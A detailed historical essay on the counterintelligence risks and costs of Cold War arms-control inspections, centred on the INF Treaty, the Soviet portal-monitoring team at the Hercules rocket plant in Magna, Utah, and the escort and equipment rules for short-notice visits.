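# Counterintelligence and security costs of hosting foreign arms inspectors

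## What a host of arms inspectors stands to lose

In an on-site inspection, officials from another state or an international body visit a state's military bases, factories or laboratories to check whether it is keeping an arms control treaty. They look at the weapons and equipment that the treaty bans or limits. The state, base or company that receives them is the host. A host that is keeping the treaty may still have secrets to protect, such as the design of a permitted weapon, the readiness of a unit or a chemical firm's recipe. The risk of exposing such secrets helped keep on-site inspection out of most treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union until 1987.

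Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers without anyone's permission, but they cannot see under a roof, and bad weather hampers them. Inspectors can look inside buildings and work in bad weather, as Baker, Hart and Doherty pointed out in *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, a 1983 study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. Inspections also push a country that cheats to build secret depots and workshops away from the declared sites, and satellites may then find them. For that reason, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), then the US Congress's research office on technology, called inspection a supplement to satellites, not a substitute, in *Verification Technologies* (1990).

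The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side could send ten-person teams to the other's missile sites and station up to thirty resident inspectors beside one plant, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official American history. The Soviets stationed theirs in Utah. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 capped each side's long-range weapons at 1,600 launchers and 6,000 warheads, the same limits listed from the draft treaty in the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990). Because START limited these weapons rather than banning them, its inspectors had to get close to missiles that the host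 meant to keep. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, lowered the warhead limit to 1,550 and kept short visits, but did not provide for resident inspectors at factories.

### Collateral information and how it leaks

Collateral information is anything an inspector can learn on a visit beyond what is needed to check compliance with the treaty. American documents of the 1980s usually call it collateral intelligence. For example, an inspector who opens a shed to check for banned missiles also sees whatever else is stored there.

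The most obvious way for inspectors to learn a host's secrets is by looking, and their equipment can help them see more. Baker and colleagues listed equipment an American team might carry, including binoculars and a telescope for day and night use. They expected hosts to object most to magnifying devices at bases where missiles covered by the treaty stood next to units that were not.

A host cannot easily refuse to let inspectors take measurements, because the treaty often depends on them. The first American teams under the INF Treaty packed tape measures, scales and cameras, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* in May 1988. A missile's length and weight identify its type, but they also help an engineer estimate what it can do. Radiation detectors, which OTA described as a way to count the warheads on a missile, pose a more serious problem,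 because a detector good enough to recognise a warhead may also record something about its design.

Inspectors take samples of air, soil or material home with them. In 1967 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency practised collecting gas from the air and soil in Arizona and Nevada, to see whether a team could tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. A laboratory that tests a sample for one substance can usually test it for others, and the host has no way to watch the testing.

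A host can also lose information through conversation. According to Harahan, the first American inspectors and escorts included Russian linguists and former military attachés to the Soviet Union. Their careers had trained them to listen. A sensible host assumed the same of its visitors and worried about what a mechanic might say in a corridor.

A visit can expose the host's communications even if the inspectors do not intercept them. When staff telephone one another about what to move and what to cover, they reveal secrets to anyone listening. OTA reprinted a warning from the Senate intelligence committee that telephone calls over microwave or satellite links were "extremely vulnerable to interception". In November 1988, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Increase in Espionage Feared* that listening equipment on the roof of the Soviet consulate in San Francisco picked up calls from as far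 away as Silicon Valley.

Recruiting a spy takes longer. A visiting intelligence officer can look for an employee with debts or a grievance and leave someone else to approach that person. American officials had recent reason to fear this, because insiders were responsible for the worst espionage case they could name, that of the Navy spies John Walker and Jerry Whitworth.

The last channel, inference, is the hardest for a host to close. OTA compared treaty monitoring to continuously assembling a puzzle from many pieces, and a spy works in the same way. A trained observer at a public viewpoint over San Diego harbour could note which warships were in port and, over months, work out the Navy's routine. According to a CIA booklet quoted by the Los Angeles Times, about 90 per cent of the technical material that Soviet services collected in the late 1970s and early 1980s was unclassified. Locking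 up classified documents therefore protects a host from only part of the danger.

### Three kinds of cost

OTA divided the burdens of hosting inspections into loss of sensitive information, expense, and disruption of work. The losses could include proprietary processes and hardware as well as military secrets. The government and the companies whose plants were inspected would share the expense. Inspections could also be intrusive and frequent enough to interfere with ordinary industrial or military operations.

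OTA added that most of the spending is meant to reduce the risk of intelligence losses. A host cannot easily judge afterwards whether the money was needed, because high spending with no known losses may mean that the protection worked or that there was little danger to begin with. Disruption can also help protect secrets. A unit that stops its maintenance while inspectors are on the base loses a day's work, but it shows them less of its routine.

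The congressional committees that ordered OTA's study asked mainly how to monitor Soviet forces, but members of OTA's own governing board raised the question of how Soviet inspections would affect American facilities.

### Why Moscow called it spying

For most of the Cold War the Soviet government treated inspection as a form of espionage. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would fly over the other and photograph its military sites, but Nikita Khrushchev refused, according to the State Department's history of the U-2 affair. The two governments then argued over inspections for nuclear testing. Seismic instruments could not yet reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors. In 1960 it asked for up to twenty inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 the Soviet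 Union withdrew that offer, saying that the West only wanted to send "NATO spies", according to a chronology in Time. By early 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviet side was again talking of two or three. Baker and colleagues thought the gap in numbers misleading, since the two governments had not agreed on who would inspect, how, or over how large an area.

On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman in the Kremlin that he would not accept a single inspection. Harriman assured him that the United States had no thought of espionage. According to Harriman's report, *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev compared the Americans to a cat that promises to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, and Khrushchev answered that it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his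 head. Harriman was in effect proposing an escort, a member of the host's staff who stays with the inspectors and enforces the limits on what they may see and do. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of that summer did not cover underground tests and contained no inspections, but escorts later became compulsory under the INF Treaty.

*On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (Shearer, 1984), a study by an American Air Force colonel, offers a reason why equal inspection rights would have disadvantaged the Soviet Union, whether or not its fear of the inspectors was sincere. Soviet analysts could follow American weapons programmes through congressional hearings, Pentagon reports and the trade press, and a secret American programme in breach of a treaty would have had almost no chance of getting funds. Moscow would therefore have learned little from inspections that it could not learn by reading, while Washington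 would have learned a great deal about a closed society.

The suspicion also had some basis. Baker and colleagues listed intelligence-gathering as one reason a state may propose inspection, and wrote that a major motive for many early American proposals was to offset the advantages of Soviet secrecy. Some proposals served domestic politics. Around 1970 the Nixon administration tied a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads to on-site inspection, including inspection of Soviet anti-aircraft sites. Moscow flatly rejected the proposal, which relieved the administration of pressure at home for a ban that many of its officials did not want. According to Shearer, the first treaty to limit strategic missiles, in 1972, became possible only after the Americans dropped their demand for inspection.

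The Soviets did not refuse all inspection, and they objected most where they had secrets to protect. Moscow accepted inspection in Antarctica in 1959, where it had little to hide, and in a 1976 treaty it agreed to foreign "designated observers" at certain peaceful nuclear explosions, at places and times it chose. In the same conversation as the remark about the cat, Khrushchev offered control posts at railway junctions, ports and airfields to guard against surprise attack. When Harriman asked whether missile bases would be included, Khrushchev said no. A real change came with the Stockholm Document of 1986, under which 35 states agreed to let small teams of foreign officers observe large military exercises and gave up the right to refuse them. The INF Treaty followed fifteen months later.

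### The same worry at American missile sites

American planners faced the same problem as soon as they imagined Soviet officers on American bases. Baker and colleagues at Pacific-Sierra Research, a defence contractor, mainly examined how inspectors might verify a proposed freeze on Soviet short-range missiles. Their last chapter considered Soviet inspectors at the sites of the Pershing, an American nuclear missile on mobile launchers in West Germany.

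Baker and colleagues' general chapters show how each safeguard against spying weakens the inspection. Advance notice lets the host warn its staff and avoid accidental breaches of security, but it also gives a cheating host time to drive the evidence away. Cameras make a team's findings credible, but both sides would be suspicious of the cameras. Baker and colleagues suggested allowing only simple cameras, sharing duplicate photographs on the spot, or sending more inspectors so that three or four people could certify what a photograph would otherwise have proved. Inspectors who brought their own equipment would need two sets of everything, so that the host could pick one to examine. Baker and colleagues even considered having a neutral country such as Austria or Switzerland supply the equipment.

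They were fairly calm about inspections of the Pershing sites, though they wanted American escorts and enough warning for units to stop or postpone sensitive operations. They advised weighing what Soviet inspectors might learn there against what Americans would learn at Soviet bases, and noted that hikers on public trails could watch the batteries on alert from outside the fence. Inspectors visiting a missile garrison would learn how many missiles and launchers were under maintenance, but little more about readiness, because the unit would have halted its normal activity for the visit. The sensitive technology was inside the warheads and guidance systems, where inspectors could not see it.

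Inspections would also reduce readiness, because maintenance, countdown training and the movement of batteries would stop while inspectors were present, and units on exercise might have to return to base. The expected effect over a year was only marginal.

They also considered when a host might legitimately refuse inspectors. Major exercises outside the agreed deployment areas could be exempt, as long as they were few, short and announced in advance. A fire or serious accident might justify another exemption, but they saw a loophole, since a host could invent an accident to keep inspectors out. A dishonest host could abuse any exemption meant to protect secrets.

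The Pershing was an easy case because soldiers already drove it around the German countryside in public view. The study's reassuring conclusion depends on that visibility and on the secrets being inside sealed components. Neither condition holds in a factory where workers are assembling those components, or in a laboratory.

### The fears of 1988

The United States included counterintelligence in its inspection arrangements from the start. The Pentagon founded the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) in January 1988 to send inspectors abroad and escort foreign inspectors at home. One of the agency's three deputy directors was responsible for counterintelligence, and the director of the FBI chose the first person to hold that post.

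That autumn ten Soviet inspectors landed in San Diego to visit a General Dynamics plant that had once made launch systems for cruise missiles. An Air Force spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that they had "the run of the place". A senior intelligence official told the paper that he expected ten of the KGB's best officers and that FBI agents would be "hanging from the rafters". He said the Russians would steal everything that was not nailed down or hidden.

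More broadly, officials feared that the thaw between the two governments would help Soviet intelligence recover from earlier expulsions. Two years before, after the Walker case and other spy cases, the United States had expelled thirteen diplomats from the Soviet consulate in San Francisco and cut the consulate's permanent staff from 41 to 26. Officials believed this had hurt Soviet spying. James Geer, who ran the FBI's intelligence division, expected Moscow to make up the loss with visiting delegations, students and the intelligence services of its East European allies. David Szady, an FBI specialist on the Soviets in San Francisco, said that spying was becoming a little easier.

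These were forecasts by officials whose job was to expect the worst, and none of the officials cited a secret that an inspector had taken. Inspectors were also a small part of their concern. Military delegations were still rare, while thousands of unofficial Soviet and East European visitors came to California every year. A ten-person inspection team, with escorts and FBI surveillance, was probably the most closely watched group of Soviet citizens in the state. The officials had a stronger case about the total volume of contact, and inspections now added a legal right to enter defence plants.

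### What a state demands, it must usually grant

A state that wants to inspect its rival must normally let the rival inspect it. Shearer thought the United States could gain by admitting Soviet inspectors, even without the right to inspect Soviet sites in return, to get Moscow used to inspections, but negotiators worked on the basis of reciprocity. According to Baker and colleagues, an ideal inspection regime would need direct access to every missile and launcher, the right to enter any other facility that could store one, frequent visits and minimal delay. One major obstacle they identified was that officials in Washington did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same freedom at American bases.

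The INF Treaty gave both sides equal inspection rights, but the Americans could visit 130 Soviet sites and the Soviet side 31 American ones, by Harahan's count. Restricting inspectors to listed sites was deliberate. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), a declassified file, includes a speech that Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, gave a week after the signing. Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. He said that only inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, could offer hope of a guarantee against that, but he did not think it in the American interest to give Soviet inspectors such a right. He accepted the risk because he thought Moscow could not test hidden missiles or train troops to use them without the United States noticing.

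## Resident Soviet inspectors at the Hercules rocket plant in Utah

Soviet inspectors and their Russian successors were stationed in Magna, Utah, a town fifteen miles west of Salt Lake City, from July 1988 to May 2001. They made only short visits to most American missile sites, but in Magna they lived nearby and checked what left the gates of Hercules Plant No. 1, an arrangement called portal monitoring. Hercules, a private company, owned the plant and had made rocket motors there for the Pershing II missile from 1982 until June 1987. Harahan's official history gives the fullest account of the posting, and the Federation of American Scientists has put part of it online as *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

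The United States accepted Soviet inspectors at Magna mainly to get a permanent post of its own at Votkinsk, a Soviet plant that assembled a permitted missile closely resembling a banned one. No American plant assembled such a missile. Harahan explains that the treaty therefore let the Soviet side monitor one agreed plant that had formerly made banned missiles. Pershing production at Magna had stopped a year before the treaty took effect, so the inspectors had little to find.

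### A plant that was still making rocket motors

Hercules closed the Pershing line but kept the plant running, and between 400 and 500 trucks and other vehicles entered and left each week. A photograph in Harahan's history shows Soviet inspectors in anti-static suits examining a rocket motor product that had just come out of the plant. Plant No. 1 was one of several rocket motor plants in the Bacchus Works complex. Hercules was also a supplier for two missiles that the INF Treaty did not restrict, the submarine-launched Trident and the Peacekeeper, a land-based missile with up to ten warheads.

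Other military work went on in the region. Hill Air Force Base, north of Salt Lake City, had a test complex west of the Great Salt Lake. In 1995 a Russian team came there under START to inspect booster motors from Minuteman and Peacekeeper missiles, according to the Deseret News' *Russian inspectors arrive at HAFB*.

Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah worried about the defence companies within 31 miles of the inspectors' compound, which was as far as the inspectors could travel under the original rules. He also expected the Soviet inspectors to be trained intelligence agents, while the United States would send hired technicians, according to *Work done*, a 2001 Deseret News article on the end of the posting. No published count exists of intelligence officers among the inspectors at Magna. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1988 that the FBI believed Moscow traditionally gave about 35 per cent of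 its diplomatic posts to intelligence officers. At that rate, a team of thirty inspectors would have included ten or eleven, but this is only a rough guide because an inspection team is not an embassy.

Inspectors watching trucks could learn how much the plant was producing, though not the composition of a propellant. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) listed accurate measurement of the flow of materials out of factories as a benefit of on-site inspection. At a plant whose remaining products are all legal, the same measurement gives the inspecting side military intelligence about the host. A team that logged every vehicle around the clock could have noticed when shipments of large motors sped up or stopped.

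Before the Senate approved the treaty, counterintelligence experts testified about the threat from Soviet inspectors in the United States, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1989). The committee then wrote a classified 350-page report on the treaty that covered, among other topics, the security implications of portal monitoring. Its public report does not give the experts' conclusions.

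### Preparing the company and the site

The first Soviet planning delegation came to Magna on 17 and 18 February 1988, more than three months before the treaty took effect. Vladimir Sadovnikov, who ran the Votkinsk works and was unusually well qualified to judge a rocket plant, came with two other officials. The agenda was routine, mainly site preparations and the inspectors' access to medical care. In April Colonel George Connell of the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) escorted a second delegation, which came to see the plant itself.

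Harahan mentions a "difficult start" to relations between OSIA and Hercules but does not explain it. The company had not signed the treaty, yet it had to send some of its trucks out by a new road and train its workforce while production continued, so some friction would not be surprising. By late June General Roland Lajoie, who headed OSIA, was publicly praising Hercules for its cooperation, though he called the previous five months "hectic".

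Lieutenant Commander James Szatkowski of the US Navy led OSIA's detachment at Magna from April. He began with a staff of four, drawn from technical managers, contract specialists and security people. Plant security was a major concern, and every employee and senior manager received training on the treaty and on security precautions. Because the inspectors stayed outside the plant, workers were most likely to reveal sensitive information at the gate, in town or on the telephone.

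Szatkowski also worked with Hercules to put up a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around the 185 acres where the company had made Pershing motors. Any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage had to leave by a single new road. The fence helped the inspectors because a missile could not leave unseen across open ground, and it also marked where their access stopped.

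Before the first team arrived, the host deliberately gave the Soviet side diagrams of the perimeter and roads, and photographs of the types of vehicle that would be leaving. These disclosures did the plant little harm and probably prevented some arguments at the gate.

### What the inspectors could see and measure

Twenty-two Soviet inspectors under Colonel Anatoly Samarin landed in Salt Lake City on 2 July 1988 and joined a colleague who had arrived earlier. They began work on 5 July, out of deference to the American holiday the day before. They watched every vehicle that left the enclosure and patrolled the fence at random times, usually on foot.

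The Soviet inspectors' right to look inside a vehicle depended on the size of its cargo. The United States had to declare any vehicle large enough to hold something as big as the first stage of a Pershing II. According to Harahan, the inspectors then used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether the cargo exceeded 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter. In December 1989 the two governments lowered the length threshold to 3.25 metres. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) says the inspectors painstakingly checked every vehicle long enough to contain a banned missile. They could watch smaller loads go by but could not examine them.

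These rules protected Hercules well because inspectors never had the right to enter the plant, so they saw finished products but not how they were made. They could record the outside dimensions of a large motor, but copying one requires knowing much more about its inside.

An X-ray machine, which could take the most revealing measurement the treaty permitted, could have shown some of that. The treaty allowed both sides to install one at the gate. The Americans did so at Votkinsk, where the Soviet hosts feared it would expose details of a permitted missile. The Soviets kept their right to use one at the Hercules plant in Magna but chose not to. CBO thought Moscow trusted visual inspection and wanted to save money.

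In late July the inspectors' monitoring station arrived by air from the Soviet Union as four prefabricated modules and two small booths for watching the exits. American officials inspected the shipment at the airport before any of it went to Magna. They had recent reason to be careful with Soviet construction, because in 1987 the public had learned of Soviet eavesdropping equipment in the unfinished American embassy in Moscow, and the Senate intelligence committee had recommended demolishing the building. At Magna, the American escorts installed the wiring and generators with the inspectors' help, and by mid-October the inspectors were working from the station.

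### Housing, escorts and travel

The inspectors first lived in an apartment complex in Salt Lake City. Under the agreed rules, the host built the inspectors' permanent housing and the inspecting side paid for it. The Soviet team chose a five-acre site in West Jordan, about eight miles south-east of Magna, where the Americans built apartments for thirty people with a clubhouse, a swimming pool and a tennis court. The complex cost $1.6 million, and the inspectors moved in on 18 April 1989.

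The Soviet government accepted American-built homes for its inspectors, which gave American counterintelligence a chance to plant listening devices during construction, as Soviet builders had done at the new US embassy in Moscow. No public evidence shows that anyone planted devices in the inspectors' homes.

American escorts accompanied the inspectors whenever they left their quarters, and at the portal they watched them work and confirmed their measurements. Lajoie told the local press that the escorts were there "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more." CBO counted 50 to 60 American staff, about two for every inspector, for each three-week rotation (approximately) at a portal in the United States. Interpreters had to be available at all times, and security staff had to protect the visitors as well as prevent espionage.

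Frequent rotation of the inspectors let Moscow send many different specialists to the plant over the years. It also gave each of them little time to recruit an employee as a spy, although a departing inspector could pass the name of a possible recruit to a successor.

No public account describes what the FBI's agents did in Utah. Watching thirty residents for thirteen years is a much larger job than watching a visiting team of ten for a few days. About a quarter of the bureau's roughly 1,000 agents in California, the state that most interested Soviet intelligence, worked on counterintelligence. The FBI probably relied on OSIA's escorts for much of the daily watching at Magna.

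American officials also had to consider how Moscow would respond to any restriction. Soviet officials at Votkinsk regularly raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and the American commanders at Votkinsk often flew to Magna to see it. Tightening the rules at Magna could have led the Soviets to do the same at Votkinsk, where the United States had more to learn.

### About $100 million for communications security

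The most expensive protection at Magna was improved communications security in the surrounding area. CBO reported that the US government had found this necessary to prevent inspectors from gathering data unrelated to the treaty. The measures had reportedly cost about $100 million.

Telephone companies at the time carried many long-distance calls on microwave beams between towers. A beam spreads as it travels, so a receiver near its path can pick up the calls without a wiretap. The Soviet consulate in San Francisco, which had listening equipment on its roof, was about 600 miles from Salt Lake City. Inspectors living in West Jordan would be close to Hercules and to the other contractors Hatch was worried about. They could hardly put up large antennas with escorts watching, but it was reasonable to fear that they might hide a small receiver.

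CBO did not say what engineers changed, which agency paid, or who reported the figure. It listed the sum among costs to the United States, so the federal government, not Hercules, presumably paid. Harahan's account of the preparations describes the fence, the road and the training, but no work on telephone lines. It is therefore unclear whether anyone rerouted local calls.

There was a precedent for rerouting calls. An article from about 1977 in the CIA's declassified files describes a project to move most government calls in Washington, New York and San Francisco from microwave to cable, where Soviet equipment could not pick them up. The work in Washington was nearly finished by then. Encrypting calls was another option. Either method would have been expensive in Utah if it covered contractors and their suppliers across a whole district as well as a few government offices. That may explain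 the size of the bill, but this is a guess.

CBO's estimates of the treaty's one-time costs show how large the sum was. The third row of the table is based on the assumption that CBO's figure for setting up the Magna portal includes the communications work.

| One-time cost to the United States | Millions of 1990 dollars |
|---|---|
| Setting up the Soviet portal at Magna | 105–110 |
| Communications security around Magna | about 100 |
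| Everything else at the Magna portal | about 5–10 |
| Setting up the American portal at Votkinsk | 45–50 |
| All one-time costs of the INF Treaty | 300–520 |

If this assumption is right, communications security made up between 91 and 95 per cent of the cost of the Magna portal, and between 19 and 33 per cent of one-time US spending on carrying out the treaty. CBO did not itemise the portal's cost, so the assumption could be wrong, but it is hard to see where else the money would have gone. If none of it went on communications, a fence, a road and some site works in Utah cost more than twice as much as the entire American post at Votkinsk, where crews had to bring in equipment from another continent.

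The United States spent $100 million on protecting communications around Magna, about twice what it spent on setting up its own inspection post in the Soviet Union. That comes to about $3.3 million for each of the thirty Soviet inspectors. Moscow paid for their housing, which cost about $53,000 per inspector.

Whether the whole $100 million should count as a cost of the treaty is debatable. Better-protected telephone lines would also have guarded Utah's missile contractors against satellites and ordinary spies, and they would have stayed useful after the inspectors left. Some of the money may therefore have paid for a general improvement that the treaty only sped up. But CBO named the inspectors as the reason for the work, and without them the government might have left the lines as they were. The treaty clearly determined when and where the money was spent.

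### Relations with the town

Time found the town of Magna unfazed by the prospect of Soviet neighbours. The Altus Times (1987), in a column on the town's wry humour, reported that a sign at the hardware store announced the inspectors' coming and advised customers to arm themselves with a bazooka. Thirteen cheering schoolchildren greeted the inspectors when they landed and gave them 1,000 folded paper cranes, according to the Deseret News' *Utah welcomes Soviet inspectors*. The children also brought a banner. The president of a school's parent-teacher association hoped the visitors would come into the schools.

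So many invitations followed that handling them became part of the detachment's work. The Soviet team leader decided which to accept, and OSIA staff drove the inspectors to every event and stayed with them. The inspectors spoke to service clubs and business groups, and especially liked sports events. OSIA did not let them visit private homes, where an escort would have found it harder to follow every conversation. The Utah State Historical Society's *The United States On-Site Inspection Agency Records, 1988-1992* (2000) lists ten folders of correspondence about these social and civic activities.

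Friendly relations with local residents meant that every dinner or ball game gave the inspectors a chance to meet people who worked in the defence industry. But the escorts could see who met whom, and residents who felt at ease with the inspectors may have been readier to mention an odd question. No published evidence shows whether the friendliness helped or harmed counterintelligence more.

Working relations settled into a routine. Samarin met Szatkowski and the detachment's senior technical manager daily in the first weeks, and the two sides' team leaders later resolved minor problems at weekly meetings. The December 1989 agreement recorded many of the remaining details, including how inspectors could use radios on patrol. Over the years the Americans relaxed the 31-mile limit and let the inspectors visit Utah's national parks and places in between, still under escort.

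### No publicly known case of spying

No public source records an inspector at Magna stealing a secret, recruiting an American or being expelled for spying. Hatch's prediction about trained intelligence agents remained unconfirmed. Public sources also record no American attempt to recruit an inspector, although the Soviet officers and missile specialists who kept arriving must have interested the CIA.

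A report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence provides a partial check on the first six months. It lists at least seventeen Americans whom investigators had connected with espionage or other security breaches in 1987 and 1988, and none of its short case summaries mentions Hercules or an arms inspector. Most were servicemen or civilian employees of the Defense Department, and most had offered their services to a foreign government, usually for money. Such volunteers need a way to reach a foreign intelligence officer. The Magna posting put Soviet officials within easy driving distance of Utah's defence workers, but the constant escorts made a private approach difficult.

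Later sources mention no counterintelligence case at Magna, but this is limited evidence that there was none. Harahan wrote for the agency that ran the escorts, which had little reason to publicise an open case, and the 2001 Deseret News article was a farewell piece. An inspector's arrest or expulsion would still probably have become public, since local and national reporters followed the teams from the day they arrived, but a successful recruitment or a secretly recorded telephone call would not have. The evidence therefore makes a scandal at Magna unlikely, but it gives much less reason to rule out small losses.

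The posting ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, when the treaty's thirteen years of inspections ran out. Amy Fielding, a spokeswoman for the detachment, told the Deseret News that the relationship had become more cooperative over the years. Hatch, who had feared spies in 1988, now said that the work in Utah had shown verification to be "the ultimate measure of any treaty". The Russians planned to lower their flag on Memorial Day and fly home two days later. They asked for help finding charities to take some of their belongings.

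The inspectors left their monitoring station behind, and it was moved to Wendover, on Utah's western border, with its Russian furniture, appliances and monitoring equipment still inside, according to *Russian Inspection Station*, an online history of the building. Leaving the building might suggest that the inspectors had not hidden receivers in its walls, but they had plenty of time to remove anything they did not want the Americans to find.

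## Escort rules and rehearsals for short visits to American missile sites

Soviet teams on short visits to American missile sites went inside workshops, depots and garages but had to leave within a day or two, whereas the inspectors at Magna stayed for years and never entered the plant. In January 1988 Reagan told the Senate that the short visits would help the United States check Soviet compliance while protecting forces outside the treaty and "other sensitive intelligence and defense facilities", according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988). The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, contains the rules for doing both.

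The treaty also limited how often the visitors could come. After an opening round of inspections in the summer of 1988, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. That made 185 in all, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections*.

### Who could come

Each government gave the other a list of up to 200 people who might make short visits. The host had 20 days to review the names, long enough for a counterintelligence service to check them against its files. It could reject a resident inspector by calling the person unacceptable. The wording for short visits is less direct. The host was to report its agreement to each name, and it owed visas only to people it had agreed to. It could also remove from the list anyone it had ever expelled, and anyone who had committed a crime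 on its territory or broken the inspection rules.

These rules kept out only known spies. They also somewhat limited the inspecting government's freedom to send its best observers, and revealed the names of its missile specialists and linguists to its rival. Moscow seems to have rarely objected. Many of the Americans at OSIA had served in the US Military Liaison Mission in East Germany, whose unstated job was to spy on Soviet forces, according to *Arms Control, With a Heart*, a Truthdig memoir by Scott Ritter, who joined OSIA as a Marine lieutenant. General Lajoie, the head of OSIA, had commanded the mission in 1985 when a Soviet sentry shot and killed one of its officers, but Moscow still admitted him with the first American team.

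Inspectors had diplomatic immunity from prosecution, and the host could not search their papers or aircraft, so an inspector's notes could leave the country unread. A host that suspected abuse could ask for consultations or send the inspector home. Both governments presumably accepted these limits because they protected their own inspectors from false charges.

Inspectors also had to keep what they learned secret, even after leaving the job, unless their own government let them disclose it. That protected the host from newspapers and third countries, but not from the rival government that had sent the inspectors.

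### From the airport to the gate

Before a short-notice visit, the inspecting side announced the team members' names and arrival time, but the team leader named the site only after landing. The team had to land at the entry point closest to the site, which on American territory was either Dulles airport near Washington or Travis Air Force Base in California. When a team landed in California, American officials therefore knew that it would visit one of only five western sites.

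| Stage of a short-notice visit | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Notice of arrival | at least 16 hours before landing |
| Naming the site | 4 to 24 hours after landing |
| Journey to the site | up to 9 hours after the naming |
| Safety talk and other briefings | up to 1 hour |
| Inspection | up to 24 hours, or 32 if the escort agreed |
| Writing the report | up to 4 hours |
| Departure | prompt return to the airport, then up to 24 hours |

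The host flew the team from the airport to the site, so the inspectors could not choose a route over other bases. The nine hours also gave the site time to stop a sensitive test or put equipment away. But this left the inspectors less confident in their results, because a cheating host could use the same hours to clear away small traces of a violation.

A 24-hour visit left inspectors little time to befriend an employee or learn a unit's routine, but it also limited how thoroughly ten people could search a large base. The limit seems to have caused few problems, since the two sides extended no short-notice inspections in the first three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment*. A team had to fly home before inspecting a second site, and that visit used up more of the quota.

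At the airport, escorts examined the team's equipment while the inspectors watched, and could impound anything the inspection did not require. Equipment stored there between visits stayed in tamper-proof containers in a room that neither side could open alone. This made it harder for the inspectors to hide a recorder in a set of scales and stopped the host from adjusting the scales.

Each Soviet inspector carried three measuring tapes, a flashlight, a compass and a device for sealing doors or containers, and the team shared four heavy-duty scales, two Polaroid camera sets and a radiation detector. With these, inspectors could measure an object's size and weight but learn little about how it worked. They could telephone their embassy during the inspection, but over lines the host provided, so they had to assume someone was listening.

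### What inspectors could see

Escorts could stay with the inspectors from landing to departure and largely decided where the team went. The escorts at each site had to include people who worked there and knew what needed protection. Because a team of ten could split into pairs, the host had to be ready to accompany five groups at once.

Inspectors had to ask their questions through the escort. This reduced the risk that a mechanic would answer a casual question too fully, but it meant the inspectors mostly heard prepared answers.

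Inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold the smallest of the host's banned missiles, missile stages or launchers. They could only measure a smaller container from the outside. They had to stay out of any room that a missile could not get into, even if the room was large enough to hold one, and they had to stop at the doorway if they could see from there that a room held nothing banned. In the summer of 1988, one team from each side measured samples of the other's missiles and launchers, and later inspectors used those figures as their standard, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

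This rule protected filing cabinets, safes and small crates without requiring anyone to explain their contents. It also kept inspectors from looking in places where either side could have hidden a guidance unit or tools for making banned missiles. The two governments accepted that gap because they had banned whole missile systems, which are hard to use without large, visible parts.

The host got more protection at sites that it had closed under the treaty and might be using for other work. At these sites, its own staff took all the measurements the inspectors requested. It could also keep a large object covered if it showed that the object was not a banned missile, for example by weighing it or lifting part of the cover. This method was developed further in later strategic arms inspections.

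Inspectors brought their own cameras, but only the host could take pictures with them. An inspector with doubts about an object first asked the escort to explain it. If the answer did not settle the matter, an escort photographed the object with the inspectors' Polaroid, and each side kept a print. This prevented inspectors from photographing whatever stood behind the object, but it let the host choose the angle. Either government could take an unresolved case to a joint commission in Geneva.

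Radiation detectors posed a greater danger to the host, so the two sides restricted their use. The Soviet Union planned to convert some bases from the banned SS-20 missile to the permitted SS-25, and American negotiators worried that a closed SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20. The SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 one, so the two gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. Inspectors measured these neutrons from outside the canister while the host watched, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. They then compared the result with measurements of known missiles. If the figures differed by more than 50 per cent, the host had to open the canister. The margin could be this wide because the test only had to distinguish one warhead from three. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random for opening, whatever the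 readings.

### Rehearsals

Before the treaty took effect, two OSIA colonels visited every listed site in the United States to check the official diagrams. According to Harahan, OSIA also ran a series of mock inspections from 7 April 1988 at American missile sites in the United States and Western Europe. The colonels in charge of escorts and operations had asked for a delay, partly because several team leaders were unavailable. Lajoie refused because the Senate might approve the treaty within weeks.

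In the exercises, OSIA's own inspectors played the Soviet teams. They spoke Russian, used the real site diagrams and talked only to the escort leaders and interpreters. They usually inspected each site twice while controllers noted mistakes. Several thousand missile and support staff were due to take part, along with companies that owned plants on the list. The exercises tested the airlift, the communications network and security precautions at every step.

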